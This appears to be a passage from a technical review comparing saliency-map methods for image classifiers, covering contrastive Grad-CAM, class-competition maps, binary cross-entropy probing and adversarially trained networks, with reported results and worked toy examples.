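Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. On nine ImageNet networks, they changed the pixels very slightly in the direction each map indicated. Following the ordinary gradient raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. Subtracting only the strongest rival class worked as well, but subtracting the average over all the other classes made little difference.

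They also trained a VGG-16 to recognise 200 bird species and selected pictures in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. Among the top two species alone, the second had an average probability of 0.288. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM credited positively for the second species raised this to 0.461, and doing the same with the weighted version of Grad-CAM raised it to 0.759. Much of what the ordinary Grad-CAM map marked for the second species evidently supported the first species too.

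A contrastive map can still assign credit to pixels outside the object. In one picture, the weighted map for the top species gave heavy credit to a few background spots. If the background helps a network tell two species apart, subtraction does not remove its credit.

These experiments did not include IG or GBP, which differ in how they handle contrasting classes. IG is linear, so subtracting the finished maps for two classes gives the same result as explaining the difference between their logits. If IG explains the probability instead, the weights on the rival classes also change along the path. For GBP, the two operations can give different results. In the small tiger and lion network, subtracting the finished maps removes the fur, but explaining the logit difference does not.

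### Letting classes compete for each pixel

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compare finished maps in a more elaborate way. They blame unspecific maps mainly on the use of logits as the explained output. The conference summary of *Hidden in Plain Sight* for ICML 2026 describes the aim as finding regions that matter for one class, "rather than merely important to the model in general". The first version of the paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), sets out the procedure:

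1. Choose a set of K classes and compute an ordinary map A_c for each class c.
2. At every pixel, apply a softmax across the classes: M_c = e^{A_c/0.1} / Σ_k e^{A_k/0.1}. The division by 0.1 exaggerates small differences.
3. Multiply A_c by M_c, and set the result to zero wherever M_c is not at least 0.01 above the equal share, 1/K.

In the small network, for example, the GBP values for stripes, fur and mane are 2, 2, 0 in the tiger map and 0, 2, 2 in the lion map. The tiger gets almost all the weight at the stripes, so they keep their credit of 2 in the tiger map. At the fur, each class has a weight of 0.5, the equal share, so the fur disappears from both maps.

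If we add a "lorry" class with an empty map, the equal share falls to one third. The fur's weight is still about 0.5 for both tiger and lion, so it passes the threshold and gets a credit of 1 in each map. Walter and colleagues present this as an advantage over subtraction, which removes shared features. In their examples, the maps for "cougar" and "lynx" mark features that separate the two animals, while the maps for "notebook" and "keyboard" both keep features the two objects share.

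The choice of classes therefore determines what the map shows. Users can name the classes they care about, compare the most likely class with the least likely, or compare several of the most likely classes with the least likely one. The last option can keep features that the likely classes share, but not if too many classes share them. Suppose ten dog breeds are compared with one class that isn't a dog. A feature that all ten breeds share equally has a weight of 0.1 for each breed, while an equal split across all eleven classes would give 0.091. The difference is too small to pass the threshold, so the feature is deleted. The project page for *Now you see me!* uses a lower threshold of 0.005, which would delete the feature once there were fourteen breeds.

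Competition also doesn't fully solve the problem of components that all the logits share. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the weights M_c unchanged for IG, because a softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the third step multiplies those weights by the original credits, which do include the added function. In the three-class network, competition leaves the fur with an IG credit of 0.5 for "tiger". Adding h2 to all three logits raises that credit to 1 without changing any prediction.

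### What competition recovered

Walter and colleagues applied competition to IG, GBP, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and the plain gradient multiplied by the input, on six networks trained on ImageNet. They built 12,500 grids of four photographs and used competition among the four classes in each grid. Each score below is the share of positive credit in the correct cell after a light blur. An even spread of credit would score 0.25.

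| Network | GBP before | GBP after | IG before | IG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| VGG-16 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Vision transformer | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The GBP result on ResNet-50 is the most surprising. If GBP's four maps were identical, every class would have a weight of 0.25 at every pixel, and no pixel would pass the threshold. The maps must therefore share a large common pattern but have small differences that contain some information about where each class is. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between GBP maps for different classes, which is consistent with such small differences, and the softmax magnifies them.

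VGG-16 gained much less, and researchers have most often used this network to show that GBP ignores the class. It ends in three fully connected layers, which mix signals from the whole picture, whereas ResNet-50 has only one. That may be why more class information survives in ResNet-50, although the study did not test this. The scores for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer are weaker evidence about GBP, because neither network uses ReLUs, so the method has to be adapted.

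IG gained less than GBP on ResNet-50, even though its maps already depended more on the class. A likely reason is that IG's maps are noisy. Where its credits change sign from one pixel to the next, different classes can have the highest credit at neighbouring pixels. Heavy blurring helped IG in the earlier grid tests and might help here if it came before the classes are compared. Walter and colleagues blurred the maps only after that comparison, and only over 11 by 11 pixels.

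The grid is a favourable setting for this procedure because the user supplies all four class names. It also lets a photograph in one cell affect the logit for another cell's class, unlike the DiFull test that Rao and colleagues used. With ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs from COCO, the share of credit inside the object's outline rose only from 0.15 to 0.22 for GBP and from 0.13 to 0.15 for IG.

Deleting the marked pixels gives some further evidence. ResNet-50 gave one picture of a zebra a probability of 1.00 for "zebra". Deleting the pixels that ordinary GBP marked for "bison" reduced this to 0.00, as did deleting those it marked for "zebra". After competition, deleting the bison pixels reduced it only to 0.97, while deleting the zebra pixels reduced it to 0.01. A picture of a cougar gave a similar result, with "lynx" as the other class. These are selected examples, but they show the common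 pattern directly, since GBP's map for "bison" had marked the evidence for "zebra".

In a test that starts from a blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, competition made little difference. On ResNet-50, one score based on the network's confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.65 for GBP and from 0.56 to 0.57 for IG. On the vision transformer, the scores for GBP and IG didn't change, and Guided Grad-CAM's fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Walter and colleagues suggest that the test gives higher scores to maps of whole objects. Ordinary GBP gave almost the same map for "coffee mug" as for "beer glass", while competition picked out the mug's handle, and a network shown only a handle may have trouble recognising a mug.

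Competition also made the maps change more when the researchers randomised the network's weights, but this is weak support because random weights are bound to scramble small differences between classes. In the later version of the paper, Walter and colleagues extend the experiments to 18 attribution methods and seven architectures, and report improvements of up to a factor of two.

### Evidence that contrast discards

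The handle illustrates an objection to all these methods. A map that contrasts similar classes will leave out a feature that doesn't help to distinguish between them, even if that feature is necessary for identifying the right group of classes.

Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, of which 100 are dog breeds. In a picture of a beagle, general dog features add 7 to the logit of every breed, and the beagle's markings add another 7 to the beagle logit. All the other logits are 0. The beagle probability is then 92%. It would be 1% without the markings and 52% without the dog features, so the network uses both.

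The following table shows how credit divides between the two kinds of feature when the baseline contains neither. The weighted contrast row applies Wang and Wang's formula to IG maps of the logits, and the other rows apply IG directly to the named output.

| Question | Output explained | Dog features | Beagle markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raised the beagle score? | Beagle logit | 50% | 50% |
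| What narrowed 1,000 classes down to beagle? | Logarithm of the beagle probability | 31% | 69% |
| What raised the beagle probability? | Beagle probability | 11% | 89% |
| Why beagle and not its remaining rivals? | Weighted contrast | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Why beagle and not another breed? | Difference between the two logits | 0% | 100% |
| Why a dog? | Total probability of all breeds | 88% | 12% |

The weighted contrast gives the dog features less than 1% of the credit, although removing them would cut the beagle probability by 40 percentage points. Its weights come from the final prediction, where the dog features have already made classes such as "lorry" very unlikely, so those classes get almost no weight. IG on the probability gives the dog features more credit because its path begins where all 1,000 classes are equally likely. IG on the log probability gives them still more because it counts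 a rise from 0.1% to 1% as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

The objection therefore holds if a contrastive map is presented as a full account of what the network used, but it has less force if the map is presented with the question it answers. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) makes the location of the decisive cue a variable in the classifier itself. This lets the model produce maps for a single class, for a group such as all the dogs in ImageNet, or for one class against another. The group map is the sum of its members' maps, and the comparison map is the difference between two maps.

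With Integrated Gradients, a user can answer every question in the table just by changing the output being explained. This doesn't work reliably with Guided Backpropagation, so the user has to make a separate map for each class and then compare them.

### A different loss for the last layer

Contrast leaves the network unchanged, whereas *How to Probe* changed how the last layer was trained and froze everything below it. The frozen networks were pre-trained in several ways, some with labels, some without, and some on pictures paired with text. On top of each, the study trained one classification layer with the usual cross-entropy loss and another with binary cross-entropy.

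Adding the same component to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy. To show how much this can change an explanation, the researchers built two last layers with identical predictions and made an LRP map for each, explaining the class "bighorn". In one map, 65.7% of the positive credit fell in the correct cell of a grid, compared with only 11.9% in the other.

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It penalises a low logit for the correct class and a high logit for any other class, so raising all the logits together changes the loss. The three versions of the small network, which make identical predictions, show the effect for the animal with stripes and fur:

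| Tiger logit | Lion logit | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Fur's share under IG | Fur's share under GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.742 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.049 | 1.331 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.049 | 0.403 | 0% | 50% |

Only binary cross-entropy differs between the versions, and it is lowest for the one in which IG gives the fur no credit. GBP gives the fur half the credit in all three, because the versions differ in how much they subtract through h2, and GBP ignores that subtraction. In this network, then, changing the loss to binary cross-entropy would make IG more class-specific but not GBP.

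In the experiments, training with binary cross-entropy consistently put more credit on the object of the chosen class, made the maps more compact and improved their pixel-deletion scores. The researchers illustrate these gains with LRP and with B-cos networks, which are designed to make their own decisions easier to explain. They report that the effect holds across attribution methods, and IG was among those they tested.

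When a single layer is trained on top of a frozen network, the IG map of a logit is a weighted sum of the maps for the network's features. The loss can change only the weights, so the network must already have contained features that separated the classes. Replacing the single layer with two or three improved localisation further, particularly with B-cos layers. The researchers suggest that classes often share features in networks pre-trained without labels, and that a single layer can't fully separate those classes.

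The bighorn example is strong evidence that a logit map can vary for reasons unrelated to the prediction. The comparison between losses is less clear-cut because the two trained layers are different classifiers. If one classifier relies less on shared features, an accurate map should highlight those features less, so its grid score would be higher even if the attribution method described both classifiers correctly.

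### Adversarial training and smoothing

Adversarial training, which changes the whole network, stopped IG and GBP from highlighting the uninformative square on BlockMNIST. Photographs have no region known in advance to be uninformative, and researchers have mostly measured other properties of the maps.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing step. The smoothing step blurs each feature map after the first block of the network, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result back to the originals. The idea for smoothing comes from an analysis of a one-layer model, in which a small change to the picture can alter the gradient map more when the output curves more sharply. The same holds for IG. Blurring should reduce the sharp changes inside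 the network.

They tested the plain gradient and IG, but not GBP, on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for ordinary, adversarial and smoothed adversarial training, in that order. Concentration is a Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has equal credit and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. Instability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, so lower is better.

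| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Concentration of IG | Instability of IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9%, 79.9%, 80.3% | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 80.5%, 80.8% | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3%, 70.8%, 66.6% | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 |

Adversarial training concentrated the credit on fewer pixels. It also made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the picture, but less stable relative to the logits. Smoothing partly restored this relative stability. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about 10 percentage points on the two smaller datasets and by 25 to 30 on ImageNette. Accuracy on adversarially altered pictures rose from 4.8% to about 54% on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.6% to 12.2% on ImageNette, or 13.5% with smoothing.

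IG's score on ROAD, the deletion test without retraining, rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 with either kind of adversarial training. It rose from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, or to 0.38 with smoothing, and fell slightly on Fashion MNIST. These scores come from different networks as well as different maps, and Song and colleagues found that smoother maps tend to do better on ROAD whether or not they contain more information.

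Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, on a five-point scale, how well each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Several students described the adversarial maps as sharper but missing structure around the object. That resembles the complaint about narrow maps, but the students were judging the maps by appearance and could not tell what the network had used.

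None of these measures compares classes. A map that put all its credit on the same pixel for every class would have almost the highest possible concentration but contain no class information. Adversarial training can also change which features a network relies on, so a sparser IG map may accurately describe a network that uses less of the picture.

Separately trained networks also vary because they start from different random weights. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that these starting weights leave noise in a network's gradient maps, and that IG can be affected as much as the plain gradient or more. A fair comparison of training methods would therefore average over several runs of each. Freezing the lower layers, as in *How to Probe*, removes most of this variation because both classifiers then share nearly all their weights.
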